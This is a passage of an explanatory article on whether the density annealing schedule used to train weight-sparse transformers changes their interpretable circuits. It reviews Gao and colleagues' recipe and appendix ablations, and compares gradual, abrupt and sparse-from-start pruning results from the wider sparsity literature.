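# Whether the density annealing schedule changes the circuits a weight-sparse transformer learns

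## What is a weight-sparse transformer, and what does a density schedule control?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind present-day language models. It consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Practically every weight in an ordinary, dense transformer is nonzero, whereas training holds nearly all the weights in a weight-sparse transformer at exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. Weight-sparse transformers come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, and they are useful there because they are easier to analyse. The circuit for a simple behaviour, meaning the units and connections sufficient to produce it, can be small enough to draw on a page.

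A model's density is the share of its weights that are not zero. (Sparsity is one minus density, and L0 is the number of nonzero weights.) The best-known weight-sparse language models begin training fully dense, and a density schedule brings them down to the target by setting the allowed density at each training step. One could also reach the same density by cutting the network down in a single step or by training it sparse from the beginning. Whether the route affects the circuits is an open question, because the final density, the architecture and the data might together fully determine them.

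### Why few connections should make a circuit readable

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each input token. Each place in the list is a residual channel. Each layer in turn reads from the stream and adds to it. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the channels, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the channels using a second set of weights. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its heads forms a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies to the current token. The individual coordinates of queries, keys and values are attention channels.

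*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, so it has three nodes and two edges.

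This kind of bookkeeping is difficult in dense models because their neurons are polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features (properties of the input, such as past tense) share neurons and channels because the model has more features to represent than it has neurons or channels. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) roughly estimated this sharing in a small model of children's stories. They trained a network in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in an MLP layer could be active at once, then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Their method limits how many neurons are active at once but leaves every neuron free to connect to every channel, whereas weight sparsity limits the connections themselves,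 for all inputs.

The argument for limiting a model's connections is that it favors keeping each feature in one place, which takes fewer weights. Suppose a model spreads one feature over five channels. Every neuron that uses the feature then needs five nonzero weights to read it instead of one, and if the total number of nonzero weights is fixed, the extra four are unavailable for other connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, presents the research's central hypothesis that a network may come out untangled if it is trained with many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

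The final limit on nonzero weights favors circuits with few connections, but while density is still high, using fewer connections has little benefit. A model that starts dense may spend much of its training in this phase, which is the simplest reason to suspect that the density schedule could affect the circuits it learns.

### How the training works

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. Their paper is on the ICML 2026 programme. A single training step goes like this:

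1. AdamW, a standard optimizer, updates every weight, including those that stood at zero.
2. In each matrix separately, the procedure keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets all the others to zero. Every matrix gets the same density.
3. The schedule lowers k a little, and the next step begins.

The sparsity constraint covers biases and token embeddings as well as the large matrices. It exempts a table of bigrams (which token tends to follow which) because a person can read such a table directly. The masking also keeps at least four nonzero weights for every neuron and attention channel, because a neuron with no connections stops learning. The models also mildly limit activations, allowing at most one in four to be nonzero.

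A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues keep the gradients and AdamW's running averages dense, so a zeroed weight still receives an update at every step. It re-enters the network only if that one update moves it past the smallest surviving weight; otherwise the next masking sets it back to zero. The mask, the pattern of which weights may be nonzero, can therefore keep changing throughout training, though the weights already in it have an advantage. The idea of annealing from a dense start comes from an older procedure in *To prune, or not to prune* (Zhu and Gupta, 2017). That procedure, by contrast, does not update masked weights, so training cannot strengthen a connection while the mask excludes it.

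Gao and colleagues lower the density linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. The learning rate also depends on the density, because they multiply the usual warmup-and-decay curve by one over the square root of L0. That factor grows about 32-fold as density falls from 1 to 0.001. Changing the density schedule while keeping the rest of the recipe fixed therefore changes the learning-rate schedule too.

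### Task pruning and the sixteen-fold result

A sparse model is still large, so finding the circuit for one behaviour takes a second procedure, called task pruning. Task pruning searches the trained model for the smallest part that can do a given task, without changing the weights. It is separate from sparsification, which happens during training.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for this purpose, each a choice between two next tokens in Python code, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quote, or whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they attach an on-off switch to every node and learn the settings by gradient descent on the task loss plus the number of nodes left on. (The switch is a step function, which has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth curve in the backward pass.) A node that is off is held at its mean activation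 over the pretraining data rather than at zero, which is called mean ablation. The search aims for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. Circuit size is the number of edges in that circuit, and a model's score is the geometric mean of the sizes over the 20 tasks, which limits the effect of a single very large circuit. The switches act on nodes but the score counts edges, and Gao and colleagues would like to remove this mismatch by pruning edges directly.

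The circuit for the quote task is an example of a good outcome, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, to find the opening quote, and the second's as its value, to copy the quote type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, so even their connections outside this task are few enough to inspect one by one.

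The main comparison is between a sparse model and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, both pruned to a range of target losses. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits are roughly 16 times smaller. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the direction of this result on three natural-language tasks, measuring circuit size in nodes rather than edges. However, he doubts that the pruned circuits always match what the whole model computes.

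The sixteen-fold gap is large, but the two models differ in both their final density and how they reached it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It shows the result of gradually annealing a model to a density of about 0.001. Separating the effects would also require a model that reached the same density in a different way.

### Four routes to the same density

*Gradual annealing* lowers density from fully dense to the target over a large part of training, as Gao and colleagues do.

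*Abrupt sparsification* lowers density to its target in one or a few steps. Engineers who compress networks call the extreme case one-shot pruning, which *Neural Language Model Pruning for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) defines as removing all the lowest-importance weights in a single step. The drop can come at any point in training, and its timing determines how much the network learns while dense. After the first 1% of training the network has learned little, but near the end it has done nearly all its learning.

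*Sparse-from-start training with a fixed mask* sets the model's connections before the first step and does not change them afterward, so the model learns only the values of those weights.

*Sparse-from-start training with a changing mask* keeps the number of connections constant but changes which ones are active, dropping weak connections and adding others during training. The procedure of Gao and colleagues would become a method of this kind if k were held at its final value from the first step, because zeroed weights can become nonzero again. That makes it a convenient comparison, since it removes only the dense phase and keeps the optimizer, the masking rule and the mask's ability to change.

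These routes overlap. *FasterAI* (2022), a software library for sparsifying networks, includes one-shot pruning among its schedules and notes that with a starting time of zero it becomes pruning at initialization, which is another name for sparse-from-start training. Moving the abrupt cut later lengthens the dense phase, up to the whole run, and spreading the cut over more steps turns it into an anneal. A schedule therefore has at least two properties that can be varied separately, the length of the dense phase and how fast density then falls, and "gradual" and "abrupt" describe only the second.

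### The shape of the ramp

Even with gradual annealing, the shape of the density curve makes a large difference. Here, D is the target density and u is the fraction of the ramp completed, from 0 to 1. Three shapes cover most schedules that researchers use or might use.

The linear ramp removes the same number of weights at every step. Zhu and Gupta introduced the cubic ramp, which they defined in terms of sparsity. If the model starts fully dense, its excess over the target density is proportional to the cube of the remaining time. They reasoned that pruning can be fast at first, when redundant connections are plentiful, and should slow down as fewer weights remain. The geometric ramp removes the same fraction of the surviving weights at every step. *Cascade Weight Shedding in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a similar exponential schedule that keeps a normalized rate of pruning constant,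 based on much the same intuition about early redundancy.

With a target density of 0.001, the three ramps divide their time as follows.

| Ramp | Density at fraction u | Share of ramp above 50% density | Share below 10% | Share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − (1 − D)u | 50% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Cubic | D + (1 − D)(1 − u)³ | 21% | 46% | 21% |
| Geometric | Dᵘ | 10% | 67% | 33% |

The last column is quick to check. On the linear ramp, density reaches 1% when 1 − 0.999u = 0.01, or u = 0.991, so less than 1% of the ramp remains. On the cubic ramp, density reaches 1% when (1 − u)³ is about 0.009, so about 21% of the ramp remains. The geometric ramp goes from 1 to 0.001 in three tenfold cuts that take equal time, so density reaches 1% after the second cut, at u = 2/3, and a third of the ramp remains.

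Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps and anneals for the first half. The last tenfold cut, from 1% density to 0.1%, then takes about 450 steps on the linear ramp, 10,400 on the cubic and 16,700 on the geometric. Each linear step removes the same number of weights, which is one in 50,000 of those remaining near the start but 1% of them once density has fallen to 0.2%. The geometric ramp removes about 0.014% of the remaining weights at every step, and the cubic ramp never removes much more than 0.03%. For a neuron with 10,000 possible inputs, the last tenfold cut reduces its connections from 100 to 10. This is plausibly the stretch in which sharing channels becomes a disadvantage and a circuit has to take its final form, and the linear ramp spends less than 1% of its steps there.

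A schedule can therefore reduce density gradually in absolute terms and still make the final tenfold cut abruptly. Gao and colleagues' schedule, as they describe it, does this. Their models then train at the target density of 0.1% for the second half of the run, with a mask that can still change, so they have time to reorganize, but they spend hardly any time between 1% and 0.1%.

People who prune language models for efficiency have kept the cubic schedule. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses it to take pretrained models to extreme sparsity. According to the paper, jumping straight to the target can destroy pretrained knowledge, while lowering density too slowly keeps disturbing the optimization. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) also uses the cubic schedule, but slows the sparse end further by lengthening the wait after each cut, from 8 optimizer steps after the first to 248 after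 the last. Both methods start from a network that has finished dense training, and their schedules aim to keep the loss low and were not chosen with circuits in mind.

How much the schedule's shape matters depends on the target density. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) also trains weight-sparse transformers with the top-k convention of Gao and colleagues, but its sparsest model keeps 10% of its weights. Reaching 10% takes only one tenfold cut, and a linear ramp spends the whole annealing period on it. A finding that the schedule does or does not matter at that density might not carry over to models a hundred times sparser.

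### What would count as a difference

Circuits can differ in three ways that matter for interpretability. Circuit size is the number of edges left after pruning the model for a task. Disentanglement is the degree to which different features and tasks use separate nodes and edges. Legibility is how well a person or an automated interpreter can describe what a node, weight or circuit does.

Small circuits are reasonable evidence of the other two, but they don't guarantee them. They are often read this way, and Gao and colleagues treat their small circuits as evidence of disentanglement. Suppose two models each solve 20 tasks with circuits of 30 edges. In the first, no edge serves more than one task, while in the second, most edges serve five. Editing one circuit in the second model will disturb several others, even though the circuits in both models are the same size.

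Some evidence suggests that legibility can also vary separately from circuit size. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two activation values and measured how much task performance remained, because an on-off feature is easier to explain fully than one whose strength also carries information. The results were noisy, but with the total number of parameters fixed, models with more nonzero weights tended to tolerate the restriction better, even though their circuits tended to be larger. If changing density can improve one measure while worsening another, changing the density schedule might do so too.

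Other methods score legibility more directly. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, then use only that description to predict whether unseen examples would activate the neuron. Their activation-sparse model scored 0.866 on this test, where guessing scores 0.5. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have explanations of their own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's behavior on new inputs.

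All of these comparisons need models with equal pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues found that lowering L0 in a model of fixed size gives smaller circuits and a higher loss, while training on more tokens lowers the loss but generally makes the pruned circuits larger. A schedule that only slowed learning could therefore produce smaller circuits, and an experimenter who didn't match the losses could mistake this effect of reduced capability for an effect of the path the density took. The choice of comparison model also affects the dense baseline of Korznikov and colleagues. Dense models of different widths scored between 0.565 and 0.667 on the neuron-description test, and the one that matched the sparse model's loss scored 0.605.

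One could test whether the schedule matters by training models with the same architecture, dataset and target density to the same pretraining loss by each of the four routes. If circuit size, disentanglement or legibility differed more between routes than between random seeds, weight-sparse training would be path dependent, meaning that the final model depends on the route to the target density as well as on the target itself. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison. Gao and colleagues tried a few other schedules, but their results bear more on loss than on circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of already trained transformers sparse while preserving their pretraining loss, and leaves open the related question of whether sparsity pressure during training itself would give different or simpler circuits.

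## What happened when the schedule was varied in weight-sparse transformers?

Nearly everything published about density schedules in weight-sparse transformers is in the appendices of one paper. Gao and colleagues changed one part of their recipe at a time, retrained the models, and compared the loss with the baseline's. Four of these tests varied how density falls or the learning rate used with it. For each, the paper plots pretraining loss against learning rate for models with 256, 512 and 1,024 residual channels, but none of the plots includes circuit size. The only evidence on how schedules affect circuits is a sentence or two in the text.

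| Part of the recipe | Baseline | Variant | Conclusion in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the anneal | First 50% of training | First 20% or first 80% | 80% was beneficial for the largest, sparsest models |
| Dense start | Density falls from 1 to the target | No annealing | Long annealing helps optimization substantially |
| Learning rate | Rises as density falls | Ordinary warmup and decay | Annealing brings no benefit unless the learning rate rises |
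| Embeddings, unembeddings and biases | Fall to the target in relatively few steps | Follow the same gradual ramp as other weights | The gradual version was very slightly worse in capability and interpretability |

The compute required is a likely reason for leaving circuits out. Gao and colleagues retune the settings of the pruning search for every task when they score a model, which takes 256 pruning runs per task, or about 5,000 for all 20 tasks. One schedule plot covers three widths, two or three variants and a range of learning rates, and every point on it would need its own score.

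Testing a range of learning rates makes it possible to compare each schedule at its best, whereas a single rate could favor whichever schedule it happened to suit. The tests are less convincing because their widest model has half as many residual channels as most models in the main experiments. Gao and colleagues also warn that numbers are hard to compare between plots because they ran many experiments with slightly different settings at different times. It is therefore safer to compare each variant only with the baseline in its own plot.

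### A longer anneal, or none

The baseline lowers density over the first half of training, and the first test compares it with anneals that end after 20% and 80% of training. Gao and colleagues found that the 80% anneal helped their largest and sparsest models and used it for them, but they do not say which measure improved.

Stretching a linear ramp slows the fall in density, but it also shortens the time the model spends at its final density. In a run of 100,000 steps, moving the end of the ramp from 50% to 80% of training gives the last tenfold cut, from 1% density to 0.1%, about 720 steps instead of 450, and leaves 20,000 steps at the target density instead of 50,000. The longer anneal helped the sparsest models even though it gave them less time to reorganize at the target density, so the descent itself may have been the harder part. All three anneals in this test are linear. A final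 cut of 720 steps is still very fast, and a ramp that slowed only near the end might have helped more.

The second test removes the anneal. With top-k masking, that presumably means training sparse from the start with a changing mask, which is very close to the experiment needed to answer the question about routes. But Gao and colleagues measured only loss. Pruning both sets of models at matched losses would have directly answered the question for two of the four routes.

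### The learning rate has to rise as density falls

Gao and colleagues multiply the usual learning-rate warmup and decay by one over the square root of L0. They call the resulting curve a sharkfin, after its shape.

Most of the increase in the learning-rate multiplier comes very late in the ramp. On a linear ramp to a density of 0.001, the multiplier is 1.4 times its starting value halfway through, 3.2 times after 90% of the ramp, about 9.5 times after 99%, and 32 times at the end. The learning rate therefore more than triples in the last 1% of the ramp, while density falls from about 1% to 0.1%. In the 100,000-step example, a model loses nine-tenths of its remaining connections and reaches its highest learning rate within the same 500 steps.

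The third test keeps the anneal but uses the ordinary learning-rate curve. Gao and colleagues conclude from it that annealing gives no benefit without scaling the learning rate. Taken literally, this means that a model that starts dense and is annealed with the ordinary learning rate reaches no better loss than one trained sparse from the start.

The simplest explanation is that the dense and sparse halves of training need different learning rates. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need larger ones, perhaps because a zeroed weight has to get back into the network in a single update. A rate high enough for the sparse half may be too high for the dense half, so an ordinary learning-rate curve is a compromise between the two. If so, annealing does help, but a badly matched learning rate cancels the gain.

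Some of the benefit may also come from the learning-rate curve rather than the dense phase. A sharkfin schedule is in effect a warmup that lasts for half the run. In separate tests, Gao and colleagues found that warmup was critical for stability at high learning rates, and that warming up over the first 5% or 10% of training was slightly better than the usual 1%. A longer and steeper warmup might therefore help a model that is sparse from the start.

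The tests cover three combinations: annealing with the sharkfin learning rate, annealing with the ordinary curve, and no annealing. Without annealing, L0 never changes, so the multiplier is constant and the learning rate follows the ordinary curve. No test trains a model at the target density from the first step with the sharkfin learning rate, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement in loss comes from the density path. The claim that annealing brings no benefit without scaling rests on comparing the model without annealing to the annealed model with the ordinary learning rate. The warning about comparing plots applies to this claim too, because the two models appear in different plots.

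### Long anneals help, yet a rapid one did about as well

In a discussion of how much compute training requires, Gao and colleagues make two statements that are hard to reconcile. They find that annealing over a large part of training "helps substantially with optimization", but they also report that schedules that "decay rapidly over the first few training steps" reached a similar final test loss.

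They raise the subject because a long dense phase would be very expensive in a large model. If hardware could skip every zero, the cost of running the model on a batch would roughly follow its density. Averaged over the whole run, density is about 25% for a linear anneal over the first half of training and 40% for one over the first 80%. A model trained at the target from the start would average 0.1%. (Training has other costs that sparse weights don't remove, such as calculating a gradient for every weight, including the zeros.)

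The two statements could both be true if long annealing helps substantially compared with no annealing, but a brief dense start is enough to get most of that benefit. This would be surprising, because a model that reaches its target density within a few steps gets almost the same training as one that starts there. Even the learning-rate curves are almost the same, since the multiplier does all its rising at the beginning. If a brief dense start works as well as a long anneal and no dense start works substantially worse, those few early steps must matter a great deal. They might, for instance, determine which weights survive the first severe cut.

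The rapid schedules may also have been less abrupt than they sound. Density could fall most of the way in the first few steps and then approach the target slowly, as in exponential decay. Such a schedule would start far more steeply than the linear baseline but spend much longer between 1% and 0.1% density. Its success would then be evidence for slowing down at the sparse end, and only weak evidence about skipping the anneal. Gao and colleagues do not give the formula, so this reading is as unconfirmed as the first.

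Another possible explanation is that the comparisons came from different models. The paper does not quantify "substantially" or "similar", and its settings changed over the project. A rapid drop could do harm at a density of 0.1% but not at 5%. The preference for an 80% anneal in the largest and sparsest models fits this idea, since it suggests that the schedule matters more as the target gets harder to reach. Alternatively, annealing might help optimization by widening the range of learning rates that work, while leaving the best achievable loss about the same.

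Other remarks in the appendices suggest that some variation in how training enforces sparsity has little effect on the loss. Finding the exact k largest entries is slow, and Gao and colleagues report that the model does not seem especially sensitive to approximate selection during training, as long as the final few steps use exact selection. In some early experiments, however, the approximation divided each matrix into groups that lined up with its rows, which imposed an unintended structure and made optimization worse. Gao and colleagues don't report how either kind of approximation affected circuits.

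They also tried replacing top-k with a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, so that training, rather than a schedule, determined the density at each step. On a toy language-modelling task, this gave slightly higher loss than top-k at every level of sparsity. However, the penalty method also started from weights that were already partly zero and needed a floor to stop training from switching off all the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the density schedule.

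The rapid schedule is the most intriguing part of the paper for the question about circuits. If a rapid drop and a long anneal do reach a similar loss, then Gao and colleagues already had pairs of models with different annealing schedules but nearly the same capability. Pruning both models on the 20 tasks would have come close to the equal-loss comparison, but they report no circuit sizes for the rapid schedules.

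### The scheduling bug

The only statement about both schedules and interpretability comes from a coding mistake. Gao and colleagues discovered that their code was not lowering the density of every parameter as intended. Most weights followed the planned linear ramp, but the density of the embedding matrix (which turns each token into values on the residual channels), the unembedding matrix (which turns the final values into predictions) and the biases fell abruptly, over relatively few steps partway through the run.

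They corrected the code so that these parameters followed the gradual ramp too, but found that this "seems to very slightly hurt model quality" in both capability and interpretability, so they kept the bug. In the paper's models, or at least those that follow its general recipe, the weights inside the attention and MLP layers were therefore made sparse gradually, while the parameters at the two ends of the network were made sparse abruptly.

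If the effect is real, it favors an abrupt schedule, at least for these parameters. It is also more interesting than its size suggests, because the loss got worse and the circuits got larger. When Gao and colleagues lower L0 in a model of fixed size, the loss gets worse but the circuits get smaller. If annealing the embeddings gradually had only made the model a little less capable, as removing weights does, one would expect slightly smaller circuits. The larger circuits suggest that the density path affected the quality of the circuits and not only how much the model learned.

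But the effect is too small to support much of a conclusion. Gao and colleagues don't report how many runs they did or how much the results varied between random seeds, so a very slight difference could easily be ordinary variation. Their plot shows only loss, for models of up to 1,024 channels. They don't report circuit sizes for either version, how many of the 20 tasks got worse, or whether a few tasks account for the change.

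The bug also affected only a small part of each model. With the paper's vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the embedding and unembedding matrices in an eight-layer model with GPT-2's usual proportions together hold about 2% of the weights at a width of 2,048 channels, 4% at 1,024 and 14% at 256. Biases add very little. Abruptly cutting such a small share of the weights can't show what would happen if the rest were cut the same way, particularly since the attention and MLP layers do most of the computation that interpretability researchers want to understand.

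The paper's definition of a circuit makes the test even less direct. An edge joins two nodes, and all the nodes are inside the attention and MLP layers. An embedding weight has a token at one end, an unembedding weight has a prediction at one end, and a bias belongs to a single node, so none of the parameters affected by the bug count toward circuit size. Any change in the score would have to come from the other weights adapting to different embeddings.

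Such an adaptation is quite possible, because embeddings determine where a circuit starts. In the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for counting nested brackets, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention layer reads it from there. If the embedding had written to 30 channels until the middle of training and then suddenly to only three, the attention layer would have had to adjust its connections quickly. Embeddings may therefore have more influence than their small share of parameters suggests. It remains unclear why such an abrupt adjustment would leave the model slightly better off.

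Another difficulty is that the bug changed two properties of the schedule at once. Under the planned ramp, embeddings would have been at half density a quarter of the way through training. With the bug, they stayed dense for longer, and then their density fell faster. The longer dense phase could have helped more than the sudden fall hurt, or the other way round, and comparing only two versions can't separate the two effects.

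### Training for longer

Training on more tokens lowers the loss but tends to enlarge the pruned circuits, so Gao and colleagues found that longer training did not generally improve the trade-off between capability and circuit size, at least with the amounts of text they used.

They do not present this as a result about schedules, but the recipe sets the length of the anneal as a fraction of training. If they kept that fraction fixed, doubling the number of tokens also doubled the number of steps at each density on the ramp and at the target afterward. The models would then have had more time to reorganize as their density fell, yet their circuits generally grew. This is mild evidence against the idea that sparse models have untidy circuits simply because training gives them too little time to reorganize. It is only mild because the longer runs also produced more capable models, which may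 use larger circuits because they have learned more about each task. Slowing the anneal without adding tokens could give a different result.

The finding also makes it harder to compare schedules at equal loss. Suppose sparse-from-start training reaches a slightly worse loss than annealing. An experimenter could train the sparse-from-start model on more text until the losses match, but the extra training would probably enlarge its circuits. The annealed model's circuits would then look cleaner even if the schedule had no effect on them.

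### Replications and released models

Later work has reused the training method without testing its annealing schedule. The independent replication on three natural-language tasks copied the sparse training almost exactly and focused on pruning, including whether the pruned circuits match what the whole model computes. Its public code covers both training and pruning, so it would be a practical starting point for a schedule experiment. *no_topk*, a two-layer model available on Hugging Face, was trained with the same procedure at a target density of 1%, but with activation sparsity switched off. Barez and colleagues, in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the anneal from dense to sparse as part of weight-sparse training and mention no comparison with other schedules.

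No published work appears to compare circuits across density schedules at equal loss, but some of the material for a partial comparison may already be public. Gao and colleagues say they have released the weights and pruned circuits of all the sparse models in their experiments, and *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, a Hugging Face page for one of them, directs readers to the rest and to code for running them. If the release includes the models from the schedule tests, another group could choose pairs with nearly equal losses and prune them without training new models. The obvious pairs to start with are the models with and without annealing, followed by those with and without the bug.

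## How does the schedule change the loss a sparse network reaches?

Research on sparse networks, most of it aimed at reducing the compute needed to run models, has found that the schedule changes the loss, sometimes by a lot. This makes it harder to compare circuits at equal loss. The experimenter has to close the gap by training the worse model for longer, giving it more nonzero weights, or stopping the better one early. Each remedy could also affect the circuits, so the experimenter needs to know how large a gap to expect.

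### Gradual pruning and its early rivals

The cubic ramp that Zhu and Gupta introduced in 2017 became a standard form of gradual pruning, but they didn't test it against one-shot pruning or training that is sparse from the start. They compared large, gradually pruned networks with small dense ones. One of their older recurrent language models, pruned from 66 million weights to 6.6 million, reached a perplexity of 80.2, while a dense model with 19.8 million weights reached 83.4. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) This is good evidence for starting large and ending sparse, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from pruning gradually.

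They found a negligible difference between pruning every 100 steps and every 1,000, which suggests that a ramp doesn't need to be perfectly smooth. In translation models, making one layer sparse at a time worked best on average among three schemes, though results varied a lot between runs. They also warned that the schedule has to suit the learning rate. If the rate is very low, the network recovers poorly from each cut, and if it is too high, pruning may remove weights before their values have settled.

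In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) came closer to testing whether the way a network becomes sparse matters. They gradually pruned a translation transformer and ResNet-50, an image classifier, to sparsities between 50% and 98%. They then trained networks with the final masks applied from the first step, some from new random weights and some from the original starting weights. Training from the original weights tests the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains small subnetworks that could match its accuracy if trained alone from their original starting weights.

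None of the retrained networks matched the gradually pruned ones. Doubling the number of training steps narrowed the gap for networks with new random weights but did not close it, and the gap grew with sparsity. The compared networks had exactly the same connections, so the gap can't be due to a poor choice of mask, and gradual pruning must have led training to better weights.

A fixed mask is the most restrictive kind of sparse-from-start training. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) introduced RigL, which starts from a random sparse network and changes the mask during training. Every 100 steps, it removes the smallest weights in each layer and adds the same number of new connections where the gradients are largest, because those should reduce the loss fastest. It replaces 30% of the connections at first and fewer as training goes on, then stops changing the mask about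 three-quarters of the way through. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test on which the dense ResNet-50 scored 76.8%.

| Training method | Accuracy at 80% sparsity | Accuracy at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed mask from the start | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| One-shot pruning at initialization, then a fixed mask | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Changing mask from the start (RigL) | 74.6% | 72.0% |
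| Gradual pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| Gradual pruning, 1.5 times the steps | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| RigL, 5 times the steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Letting the mask change closes 4.0 points of the 5.0-percentage-point gap between a random fixed mask and gradual pruning at 80% sparsity, and 6.2 of 8.1 points at 90%. Most of the fixed mask's disadvantage therefore doesn't come from missing a dense phase. At the standard training length, gradual pruning still leads by 1.0 point at 80% sparsity and 1.9 points at 90%. Evci and colleagues took the pruning figures from earlier work by Gale and colleagues, so small differences between gradual pruning and the changing mask could also reflect differences in setup.

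The ranking also depends on what the experimenter holds constant, because sparse-from-start training does worse than gradual pruning for the same number of steps but better for the same compute. At 90% sparsity, RigL, a sparse-from-start method, needs about as much arithmetic with five times the steps as ordinary gradual pruning does (0.52 and 0.51 times as much as dense training) and is 1.8 points more accurate. The extra steps are a problem for comparing circuits, though, because they tend to enlarge them.

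Top-KAST, a later method, also trains at constant density with a changing mask. It computes the network's output with only the largest weights but updates a somewhat larger set, so excluded weights can grow large enough to be used again. It closely resembles top-k magnitude masking without annealing.

### When to start and stop pruning

*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic search over schedules for language models. Each model first trains dense. It then loses a fixed fraction of its remaining weights every 100 steps, so its density falls geometrically, and finally trains with a fixed mask to recover. The researchers prune the linear layers and leave the embeddings dense.

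The experiments used a model with 162 million parameters and compared ten ways of dividing the compute between dense training, pruning and recovery. Each was tested at four final sparsities from 20% to 80% and two training lengths, for 80 combinations in total. Starting to prune after 25% of the compute and finishing at 75% gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. With pruning fixed at half of the compute, a dense phase of 25% beat both 0% and 50% in seven of eight cases. A long dense phase hurt the sparsest models most, leaving them little compute for recovery.

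These percentages are shares of compute, and a training step takes less compute as the model gets sparser. At 80% sparsity, a step in the recovery phase counts as a fifth of a dense step. Measured in steps, the recommended schedule trains dense for about the first 10% of the run, prunes until about halfway, and spends the remaining half at the target density. (This fits the paper's statement that the average parameter count at 80% sparsity is about 40% of the starting count. If the percentages were shares of steps, the average would be about 55%.) The recommended schedule therefore stops pruning at about the same point as the standard anneal of Gao and colleagues.

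Because compute was held constant, the schedules also processed different amounts of text. At 80% sparsity, a run with no dense phase gets about 40% more steps than the recommended schedule, and a run that stays dense for half of its compute gets about 40% fewer. Training on less text may partly explain why runs with a long dense phase did badly. The difference in text also makes the result for a short dense phase more convincing, because runs without a dense phase did worse in at least seven of the eight cases despite training on more text.

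Even those runs began at full density, with a gradual reduction from the start. Jin and colleagues did not test a single abrupt cut or training at the target density throughout, so their result concerns how long to stay dense before gradually reducing density.

They also found that the best learning rate for dense training was at or near the best for sparse training. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that sparser models need higher rates, but the search was too coarse to tell. Its three rates were spaced fourfold apart, whereas scaling the rate by one over the square root of the density would raise it only 2.2-fold at 80% sparsity.

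### Can average density predict the loss?

Jin and colleagues also propose a simple rule for predicting the loss from the schedule. They start from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula that predicts a dense model's loss from its parameter count and the amount of training text, and replace the parameter count with its average over training:

L = A / N̄^α + B / T^β + E

L is the final loss, N̄ is the average number of active parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. According to this rule, a model that starts large and ends sparse should reach about the same loss as a dense model whose size stays fixed at the sparse model's average number of active parameters.

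The rule fitted their results quite well. They used 30 models, covering three sizes, two training lengths and five sparsities from 0% to 80%, and the predictions missed the actual loss by 0.016 on average. In a larger test, they pruned a model with 1.14 billion parameters to 50% sparsity and compared it with a dense model of the same average size. The scores were 2.44 for the sparse model and 2.46 for the dense one. (The paper calls these perplexities, but values this low are almost certainly losses.)

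The rule's typical error of 0.016 is larger than the 0.01 margin between some of the best schedules, so the rule is too imprecise to choose between good schedules. The fit also used only runs with tuned settings.

The theoretical argument for the rule is less exact than the fit. Jin and colleagues assume that loss falls as a power of the compute used so far, and that each step's compute is proportional to the number of active weights. If every unit of compute reduced the loss by the same amount, the total reduction would depend only on the sum of active weights over all steps, and therefore on their average. But under their power-law assumption, the reduction per unit of compute falls by more than half whenever total compute doubles. They call this reduction essentially constant after about the first hundred rounds of pruning, which is true only in comparison with its steep early fall. They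 also ignore the jump in loss after each cut because they saw little lasting harm from these jumps in their gradual runs, but a single cut to a density of 0.1% might do lasting harm.

The rule would matter a lot for weight-sparse transformers, because schedules that reach the same target density can have very different average densities. With a target density of 0.001, a linear ramp over the first half of training gives an average density of about 0.251 over the whole run. A cubic ramp of the same length averages 0.001 + 0.999/4 during the ramp and about 0.126 over the whole run.

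| Route to a density of 0.001 | Average density over training |
|---|---|
| Linear ramp over the first half | 0.251 |
| Dense for the first quarter, then one abrupt cut | 0.251 |
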